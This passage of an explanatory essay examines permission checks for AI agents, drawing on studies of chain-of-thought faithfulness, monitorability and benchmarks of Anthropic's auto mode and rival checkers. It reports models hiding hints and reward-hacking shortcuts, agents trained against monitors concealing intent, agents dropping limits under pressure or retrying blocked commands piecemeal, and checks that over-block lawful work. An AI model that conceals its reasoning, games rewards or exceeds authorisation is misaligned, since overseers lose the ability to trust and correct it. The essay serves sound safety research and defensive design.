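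Richard Holton's explanation, in *Norms and the Knobe Effect* (2010), is the most useful one for permissions. He argues that anyone who knowingly violates a norm violates it intentionally, but that people conform to a norm intentionally only if they are guided by it. The chairman isn't guided by any norm about the environment. Holton's argument also explains people's responses to a story in which a businessman knowingly breaks a Nazi racial law for profit. They tend to say that he broke the law intentionally, although few of them think that breaking it was bad.

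In case A of the cloud bill, the agent shuts down the idle machines only to save money. If the job stops, a manager who knows of a company rule against risking other teams' work may well say that the agent stopped it intentionally. On Holton's account, that judgment is evidence that the agent knowingly broke a rule, not that it aimed to stop the job. If the company already blocked actions for breaking the rule, adding a penalty for bad intentions based on the manager's opinion would count the same breach twice.

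Fiery Cushman's *Crime and Punishment* (2008) separated aims, beliefs and outcomes more cleanly. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed her actions would burn it, and whether the hand got burned. People's judgements of whether she acted wrongly depended mainly on her state of mind, and her belief mattered more than her desire. Their judgements of blame and punishment depended on both her state of mind and whether she caused the injury.

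In another of his stories, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's food, mistakenly believing the rival is allergic to them. People punished the runner less if the rival then died from hazelnuts the cook had used than if the rival was unharmed, although the runner's act and intention were the same in both cases.

A permission comes before any outcome, so granting one is more like judging whether an act is wrong than deciding how much to punish it. Cushman's results suggest that people who review an agent's record after an accident will judge a 5% gamble more harshly than people who assess the same gamble in advance. When people consider an actor's state of mind, they seem to care most about what the actor expected to happen, which complicates the case for tracking aims.

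### How people judge machines

People readily attribute aims. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from each other.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people a story in which a person, a company or a robot knowingly takes a risk of serious harm. Participants attributed similar mental states to all three and judged their actions similarly wrong. When participants had the option of saying that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a metaphorical sense, most did not choose it.

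In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to people and machines in more than 80 scenarios. Participants tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by the outcome. The two results are compatible, because someone can attribute an aim to a machine and still give it little weight.

Neither study tests whether people identify a machine's aims correctly. The experimenters invented the stories, so participants' answers about the robot couldn't be checked against any facts beyond the story. People are willing to see aims even in moving triangles, which is a reason to be careful with their opinions about the aims of an agent that writes fluent English.

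### How people explain their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people often can't accurately explain why they acted, so asking them may not correct outsiders' bad guesses. In one experiment, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have had any effect.

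Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as a bystander would. Their evidence was that people who had only heard an experiment described gave much the same reasons as its participants. Critics have objected to the stockings example. Newell and Shanks (2014) suggest that people examined the pairs from left to right and kept a slight preference for the latest one. Position would then have affected their choice only indirectly, and participants who denied choosing by position would not have been badly wrong.

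Later experiments avoid that objection because participants had to explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches. Many gave reasons that could only apply to the face in front of them. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had originally chosen wasn't wearing any.

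In a 2012 study, the same group secretly reversed some of people's answers on a questionnaire about moral issues, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Many then argued for it.

These people sincerely gave a sensible reason because someone asked for one. Even a person's sincere and articulate explanation of their own choice is therefore weak evidence about what caused it.

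### Whether models report what influenced them

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Its faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons match what produced the answer. Researchers can't observe this match directly, so they use much the same method as in the stockings experiment. They add an influence they control, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model mentions the influence.

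In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether models accurately explain their answers, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one setup, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always A. The models then picked A more often and wrote plausible arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Across 13 tasks, such cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

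Those models had little training in step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two that had a lot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with one of six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion or a leaked answer key. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. They also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that was rewarded. The models learned to use the hints almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

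Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied a similar design to 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and 498 questions. A hint moved the answer to the wrong option it named in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases on average, from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and a model's size predicted little. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

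| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden labels in the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates are higher than Chen's, but they don't show that models have become more honest. Young's hints were more explicit, and the same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's. The rates also depend on the scoring method. For the figures above, a model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Another method, which began by searching for keywords, gave an overall rate of 82.6% and raised the rate for hints that gave a professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. The two methods can disagree when a model mentions the professor's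 opinion, appears to set it aside, and then gives the professor's answer.

Where a model acknowledges a hint matters for a permission check. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did so in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. The log in the cloud bill example is more like a final answer than like reasoning, so a company that keeps only the agent's summaries may be discarding most of the acknowledgements.

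AI agents get much of their information from tools, files and web pages rather than from the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether the source matters in 15 open-weight models. Each task included a preference, such as what the answer should favour, either in the user's message or in a tool's result. All 15 models followed the preference without mentioning it more often when it came from a tool. In 28 of 30 comparisons, they also did so more often when they had to infer the preference than when the text stated it. Asking the models to reason for longer helped consistently only for the GPT-OSS models.

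Planted hints are artificial, and a model might report ordinary influences more accurately. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, started with surprising behaviour on ordinary prompts and edited the prompts to find its cause. Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30. Another model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the researchers traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". They also found unfaithful reasoning that occurred without planted hints.

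Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether a model has information about the causes of its own behaviour that an outsider lacks. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour. A model trained on records of the other model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did after the same training. This result is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, though some researchers have found signs of inside information in tests with planted hints.

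Tools that read a model's internal activity didn't improve predictions either. The edits were more informative. Each investigation took 5 to 15 experiments and cost about $1 to $2.

### Why rewarding good reasons can produce bad evidence

Developers may be tempted to train a model not to write down bad reasons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that did this by accident. The run penalized the model for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that score well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. The penalty was supposed to depend only on the model's work, but it was also applied to its written reasoning.

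The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

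For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention about 11. If the signs in the solutions track the true number, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start, and the model mentioned about 80 and did not mention about 46. Mentioned shortcuts therefore fell by only about 10%, much less than the use of suspicious words did, while unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A developer who watched only for those words would have thought the problem was disappearing. The run was small and didn't produce a model that Google released, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

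Nothing in this requires a plan to deceive. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, so it is worth 0.6 points on average, while a shortcut always passes. The developer now deducts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut:

| What the model does | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
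| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt earns more reward than a shortcut the model discloses, as the developer wanted, but a shortcut it doesn't mention still earns the most. Training reinforces whichever of the model's occasional behaviors earns the most reward. Google's model already failed to mention roughly one shortcut in nine, so training could reinforce that silence. To change what the model does, the developer would have to detect the shortcut in the program itself and stop rewarding it.

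Google cites this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw the same effect: agents trained hard against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intent and kept hacking.

A permission check could accidentally create this problem. In case B of the cloud bill, the agent honestly records that it wants to stop the other team's job, and the check blocks it. If the company later trains the agent on which of its requests succeeded, the training will reward the innocent wording of case C. The agent could then learn to direct the intention, as Pascal's gentlemen did. This risk is one argument for removing agents' reasons from permission checks.

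Training can make a model's written reasons unreliable even without penalising them. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, notes on an interview with Bronson Schoen of the safety lab Apollo Research, describes research in which training rewarded a model for behaviour that conflicted with its stated values. As the behaviour and values diverged, the model argued its way around those values more and became better at convincing a monitor. Schoen concludes that messy, jargon-filled reasoning is a better sign than polished reasoning, because it suggests that training put less pressure on the text. That is plausible, but it would be hard to use as a rule for checking agents, since many harmless agents also write well.

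### False statements, honest mistakes and rationalisations

Researchers call all of these mismatches unfaithful, but a wrong reason in a log can have several causes. For example, the cloud-bill agent might write "these machines were idle" when that is false or does not explain its choice.

The explanation in the log might be a false statement, if the agent's earlier reasoning shows a plan to stop the other team's job and the agent logs something else. It might be an honest mistake, if the agent chose the machines because it thought they were idle but had misread the activity record. In that case, the log gives the agent's reason correctly but is wrong about the machines. Or it might be a rationalisation, if the agent picked the machines for some other reason, perhaps because they came first in a list, and then supplied the sort of reason people usually give for shutting machines down.

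The people in the choice-blindness experiments were rationalising, and much of the evidence on models fits rationalising better than lying. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, compares such reasoning to a "defense attorney" who argues for a conclusion the model has already reached by a shortcut. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies a clear example, in which a model has to repair faulty code so that it passes certain tests. The model's reasoning describes a real analysis of the fault, but the program it submits is just a table of the answers the tests expect.

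It is hard to tell from this example alone whether the model was lying. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test can show that a stated reason wasn't the real one, but it can't distinguish a lie from a rationalisation. Showing that a statement was a lie requires evidence that the agent had the true reason available and gave a different one. The gap Young found between models' reasoning and their answers comes closer to such evidence, since the models had already written about the hint in their reasoning. But leaving the hint out of a multiple-choice answer isn't a false statement, because nobody had asked the models what influenced them.

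If the agent made an honest mistake, the company should give it better information. If it rationalised, asking it for fuller explanations will mostly produce more rationalisations. If it lied, the company has reason to distrust its other statements and perhaps to take it out of service.

### When written reasoning is good evidence

Written reasoning can leave something out and still help people detect or predict what a model does. Baker and colleagues (2025), who reported hidden intent, also compared two monitors on an agent that hadn't yet been trained against a monitor. The one that could read the agent's reasoning caught 95% of a set of systematic hacks, while the one that saw only its actions caught 60%. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models' explanations of themselves help observers predict what the models will do.

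How reliably a model's written reasoning reveals its aims depends largely on whether the model needs to write that reasoning down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model uses to work something out from reasoning that only justifies an answer. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything, so hint experiments mostly test reasoning that justifies an answer. If a harmful plan takes many steps, the model may have to write some of them down. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often reveal their intent when a hack takes exploration and several steps, but often don't when it is direct. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested the connection by inserting errors into models' reasoning to see whether the rest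 changed, and found that the effect of the reasoning depended on the task's difficulty.

This is a problem for permissions because an agent's reasoning is most informative about elaborate plans and much less so about simple actions, which can be just as destructive. An agent that has to search the network for the other team's job, work out which machine it is on and time a shutdown will probably leave traces of this in its reasoning, while one that already knows the machine's name needs only one command.

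An agent's actions can also reveal what its reasoning doesn't. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong investment firm whose agent was told to email only existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. A simulated manager kept pressing it to reach more people. The agent argued well for staying within the limits, and wrote of one proposed reading of the manager's request, "That's not a legitimate reading of the data." Yet in all 15 runs under the strongest pressure, it made at least one search that dropped one of the limits. It emailed people outside the permitted group in far fewer runs (the paper gives both two and four).

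The agent may have looked at a larger group and then decided, for the reasons it gave, not to contact them, so the wider searches don't prove it was insincere. But which limit it dropped depended on the firm's records. When ignoring marketing consent would add the most people, the agent dropped that limit in every run. With different records, it kept the consent limit and relaxed the one on investor type. That pattern suggests it was trying to reach more people, an aim that was not evident from its arguments for restraint. A check could restrict the searches without determining the agent's aim.

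The cloud bill shows how much more an admission is worth than an innocent explanation. Suppose a check begins with a 1% suspicion that the agent wants to stop the other team's job. Suppose also that a harmless agent writes something that looks like an admission 1% of the time, and that a hostile agent hides its aim as often as Google's model hid its shortcuts:

| Hostile agent keeps quiet | Suspicion after an apparent admission | Suspicion after innocent reasoning |
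|---|---|---|
| 11.2% of the time | 47% | 0.11% |
| 36.4% of the time | 39% | 0.37% |

An apparent admission is strong evidence in both rows. Reasoning that looks innocent lowers an already low suspicion, but the suspicion that remains is more than three times as high in the second row as in the first. So training that discourages admissions mainly weakens a clean record as evidence of innocence. It also makes admissions rarer, which this table doesn't show. The figures assume that agents hide hostile aims about as often as they hide shortcuts in coding tasks, and the true rate for hostile agents could be much higher.

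Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring models' reasoning for an intent to misbehave, alongside other safeguards. They warned that the ability to do this might be easily lost, and asked developers to consider how development decisions would affect it. The warning now looks justified. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. She also notes that OpenAI's chief scientist was one of Korbak's co-authors.

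OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. Both are imperfect measures, but OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked related properties in its pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

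## Experiments on permission checks that see or ignore the agent's reasons

A company that doubts its agent's written reasons can pass them to the permission check with an instruction to treat them sceptically, or it can withhold them. Anthropic withholds them in Claude Code's auto mode, where a model handles most of the approvals that the programmer would otherwise give. During 2026, Anthropic and several outside groups tested checks of this kind. Some of them also gave the check other information, such as the agent's goal, the terms of the user's permission or the effects of a trial run.

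### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once, as do actions the user has already approved through a narrow rule. Auto mode doesn't apply very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since programmers can review them through version control. Everything else, including commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to a checking model.

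The checking model works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Because the second stage reviews only blocked actions, it can reverse a mistaken block but can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage allowed.

At each stage the model compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. The block rules cover destroying data, weakening security, relying on things the agent has no basis to trust, and interfering with other people's work. The model is instructed to judge what a command would really do. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should judge the script's contents. Consent is also defined narrowly. Anything the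 agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an order.

In auto mode, the model that checks the agent's actions receives only those actions and the user's messages. Auto mode removes whatever the agent wrote about its actions, including the short descriptions attached to commands, so the model would receive npm test without "Run the test suite". Anthropic removes this text because an agent could use it to persuade the model to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. Auto mode also removes the results of earlier actions, mainly because files and web pages can contain planted instructions. Without those results, if the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the model can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made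 it up.

In the cloud bill example, cases A, B and C differ only in the agent's aim and what it wrote in its log, so the checking model would receive the same material in all three. It would probably block them all, because the user never named the machines and a default rule protects shared resources that the agent didn't create. But it would not see the admission in case B, which is strong evidence of a harmful aim. Anthropic responds that a separate monitor can read the agent's reasoning, and that the checking model and the monitor can each catch things the other misses.

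After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

### What Anthropic found when it varied the inputs

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its checking model did worse on a set of real over-reaching actions when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. It describes adding the messages and results together, so the comparison doesn't establish which of them made the model perform worse.

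A version given only the actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic published no figures for either version, so outsiders can't judge how large the differences were. Their direction makes sense, though, because the user's messages are the only part of the record in which the user agrees to anything.

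It did publish error rates for the version it released:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Over-reaching actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Whether the second stage is worth having depends on how common over-reach is. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 actions over-reaches, or 10 in 10,000. Over those 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would miss about 0.7 of the over-reaching ones and wrongly block about 850 ordinary ones. Both stages together would miss 1.7 and wrongly block 40. Adding the second stage would therefore let through one more over-reaching action and prevent about 810 needless interruptions. Even then, about 40 of the 48 blocks would be mistakes.

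The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions where an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes over-reach that nobody noticed.

### Why most misses concerned consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model correctly identified that the command would delete something or change shared infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a project), and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the shared copy of the work. The user hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once, and the model treated that as standing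 approval. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In these mistakes, the model misjudged authorisation, the third thing a permission could track. Better information about aims wouldn't have prevented them, because the agents were trying to help, and a better forecast of effects wouldn't have helped much, because the model had already identified the harm.

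*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access various defences leave open, found a related pattern. The researchers tested auto mode on particular actions by putting an instruction to take each one in the system prompt, the background text a developer supplies before the conversation starts. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action they tried. That is reasonable if the user is entitled to authorise the action, but actions often affect other people too, such as the other team in the cloud bill example, who never sent a message.

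Handing work from one agent to another creates a similar problem. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the second agent does on that instruction looks fully authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the handover, when the instruction can still be compared with the user's original words.

### People and auto mode on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares auto mode with human reviewers. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

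The share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and both missed 110. People who approve prompts this readily add almost nothing as a second check, since requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

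This is good evidence that tired people are poor at spotting danger in a stream of approvals, but weaker evidence that auto mode makes better decisions overall. The testers weren't risking their own projects, and they might have been more careful at work. The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused, and a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. Plainly dangerous commands mainly test whether auto mode can recognise danger, which it could already do in March, when most of its examined misses involved dangers it had recognised. Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned all these tests, although it published enough of the tester study's counts for others to work with. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

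By August, Anthropic had also changed what the checking model receives. The model now gets the current state of the project before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether the destination is public or private before the agent uploads code. In a test by Apollo Research with synthetic attacks, changes that mainly added such context cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. The check still ignores the agent's reasons, because this context comes from the agent's surroundings rather than its account of them. Auto mode is also now designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even at the user's request.

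### Requests that leave the target unclear

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's consent is hard to judge. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests covering four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling stale computing jobs, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files. The requests vary in how directly the user asks, how many things the wording could cover, and whether the targets are in a low-risk or high-risk area.

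A fixed rule determines what each request authorises. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorises the agent to cancel one particular job, and the agent must leave alone another job that has the same ticket number but isn't the user's. Ji and colleagues used a Claude model to apply the rule to each action, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

In April 2026, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode attempted 253 actions that changed something:

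| Actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the checking model | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The most damaging result is in the middle row, where the checking model blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones. On these tasks, a block was therefore almost no indication of whether the user had agreed to the action. The agent sometimes retried a blocked command piece by piece, which inflates the 32% figure. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no check.

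The bottom row has a simpler cause. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the project file that listed them. It wasn't evading anything. Auto mode lets such edits through without a check, on the assumption that they are ordinary programming.

Auto mode also missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target, compared with 78% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues suggest that the model treats large batches as risky without working out who owns each item, but caution that the mix of tasks explains part of the difference.

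These rates are compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, which is much less common in ordinary work, and Anthropic has changed auto mode since. The results do show that in such cases the check lacks relevant information, such as the list of jobs. That list usually makes clear whether a job belongs to the user, but auto mode removes it from what the check sees because it is the result of an earlier action.

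### A reviewer that reads the agent's goal

The agent has seen the list but the check has not, so it might help to let the agent say which jobs it means to cancel and why. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Intent Contracts* in November 2026, using 96 of the AmPermBench requests and leaving out the branch tasks. The agent was a GPT-6.1 model from OpenAI, and a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reviewed its commands.

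A blind reviewer read the user's messages, a record of earlier commands and the proposed command, much as auto mode's checking model does. An informed reviewer also read the agent's goal and a quotation from the user that the agent offered in support. Before the review, a program confirmed that the user had written the quoted words. The informed reviewer was warned in its instructions that a genuine quotation might not cover the command.

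Many runs stalled because the original requests used unexplained names such as "the workbench lane", and the agent stopped to ask what they meant. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the requests again with a sentence explaining the name. Each figure below is a number of runs out of 96:

| Outcome | Blind reviewer | Informed reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests: unauthorised change | 10 | 2 |
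| Original requests: any change | 20 | 9 |
| Original requests: task completed safely | 10 | 7 |
| Clarified requests: unauthorised change | 25 | 18 |
| Clarified requests: any change | 58 | 37 |
| Clarified requests: task completed safely | 32 | 19 |

Letting the reviewer read the agent's goal seems to help a lot on the original requests. Nine requests went wrong only under the blind reviewer and one only under the informed reviewer, a result unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.021). But part of the difference arose because the agent did less under the informed reviewer, changing something in only 9 runs.

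On the clarified requests, the difference in unauthorised changes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143), while the difference in completed tasks almost certainly isn't (p = 0.001). Of the runs that changed anything, 49% included an unauthorised change under the informed reviewer and 43% under the blind one. The informed reviewer refused 154 proposals, and the blind reviewer refused 89. Seeing the stated goal seems to have made the reviewer refuse more often without making it any better at telling authorised commands from unauthorised ones.

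The comparison is imperfect because the informed reviewer had to refuse if the goal and the command didn't match, a ground for refusal that the blind reviewer lacked. The program also rejected false quotations before any review. Each request ran once under each reviewer, with a single pair of models.

The pattern of errors suggests why the agent's stated goal helped so little. On the clarified requests, neither reviewer let through an unauthorised change when the user named the exact target or a single ticket. All the errors came from requests that covered a range of tickets, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". The agent had to decide which jobs this meant, and it sometimes chose the wrong ones. Its stated goals rarely named the jobs, although its commands usually did. The reviewer couldn't see the list of jobs to check the choice, so a fuller and more faithful goal would only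 have described the mistake more accurately.

Anthropic's check did worse when it received both the agent's messages and the results of its actions, whereas the goal and quotation in Wang and colleagues' test mostly made the reviewer stricter. The outcomes may differ because the tests added different information. In Anthropic's test, the results of the agent's actions, rather than its messages, may have caused the trouble. Wang and colleagues left out action results, added only a short goal and a quotation, and told the reviewer to trust neither.

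### The same action with different authorisation

If the agent's reasons don't settle what the user agreed to, a company could give the check direct evidence of the agreement. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested how well models use such evidence. Their benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, contains 50 scenarios, each with one action in four contexts, two that authorise it and two that don't. For example, an employee may make a $75 refund under an active delegation with a $100 limit, but not after the delegation has ended.

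Three people with security expertise labelled the 200 contexts independently and agreed on 186 of them before discussing the rest. The purpose, the action and its effects stay the same within each scenario, so a check based on aims or effects alone would have to give the same answer all four times and be wrong twice.

Jing and colleagues ran eight checks on 160 of the contexts, half of them lawful. Two got every answer right. One was a mid-sized Qwen model that reasons before answering, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges cases against a policy its user supplies. For comparison, they included Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content. It allowed all 80 lawful actions and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, which isn't surprising, since an unauthorised refund contains nothing offensive.

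The study also shows how a broken check can look like a strict one. In one version, a smaller Qwen model had to write out its findings along with its decision. This check blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but in 58 of those cases the program blocked the action by default because it could not read the model's answer. The check also allowed only 10 of the 80 lawful actions. When Jing and colleagues forced the answers into the right format, the check still blocked every forbidden action and allowed 71 of the lawful ones.

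Adding a second check can also block lawful requests. On 1,215 formal access requests from public software examples, the larger Qwen model wrongly approved 1 and wrongly refused 10. Requiring gpt-oss-safeguard to agree removed the wrong approval but also rejected 171 lawful requests that Qwen had granted.

The best of these checks did far better than auto mode on AmPermBench, probably because they had an easier task. They only had to apply a policy, a grant and its current status, all given in writing, whereas auto mode had to guess ownership from a user's vague phrase. Real users rarely write down the limits of a delegation, though an organisation could record them for refunds, shared machines and other things it already manages.

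In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) measured what influenced an agent's action without relying on the agent's own account. They removed parts of the text the agent had read and estimated how much support for the action disappeared. Some security tools treat an action as suspicious if most of its support comes from outside the user's message.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice and either supplies her account number or leaves the agent to look it up with a banking tool. The user has authorised the same transfer either way. Yet across 24 matched cases, moving a detail from the user's message to a tool's result always pushed the measure of what led the agent to act in the suspicious direction, with both of the models used for scoring. On average, this moved the measure further than changing the action to one the user hadn't authorised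 did, such as paying somebody else. So even direct evidence of what led an agent to act can be a poor guide to whether it had permission.

### Showing the check what a command does

A check can also learn about effects by trying the command out. In October 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, described a system called Caper that does this in five steps:

1. It saves a copy of the isolated workspace where the agent is working.
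2. It runs the proposed command there, with no network connection.
3. A program records which files the command changed, which sensitive files it read and which outside addresses it tried to reach.
4. A checking model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task.
5. If the model approves, the results stay. If it refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues studied the npm test problem, where a harmless-looking command runs a script that nobody has read. They built 102 tasks in which a routine request leads the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a check that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart.

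They varied what the checking model received:

| What the checking model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

The full conversation made the model more cautious but no better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones, much as the stated goal did in Wang and colleagues' test. The same model also predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to. Using these predictions prevented at least as much harm as using the observed effects, but the model remained unsure and blocked most of the harmless twins. Adding the conversation to the observed effects seems to have made the model slightly worse. The difference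 is only about seven tasks, but it is consistent with Anthropic's experience with longer records.

When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's check with their own inside Claude Code, harmful outcomes on these tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, where the danger wasn't always hidden inside a tool, they fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%. Both checks ran on the same OpenAI model, so the comparison between the two designs is fair, but auto mode may perform differently with Anthropic's own checking model.

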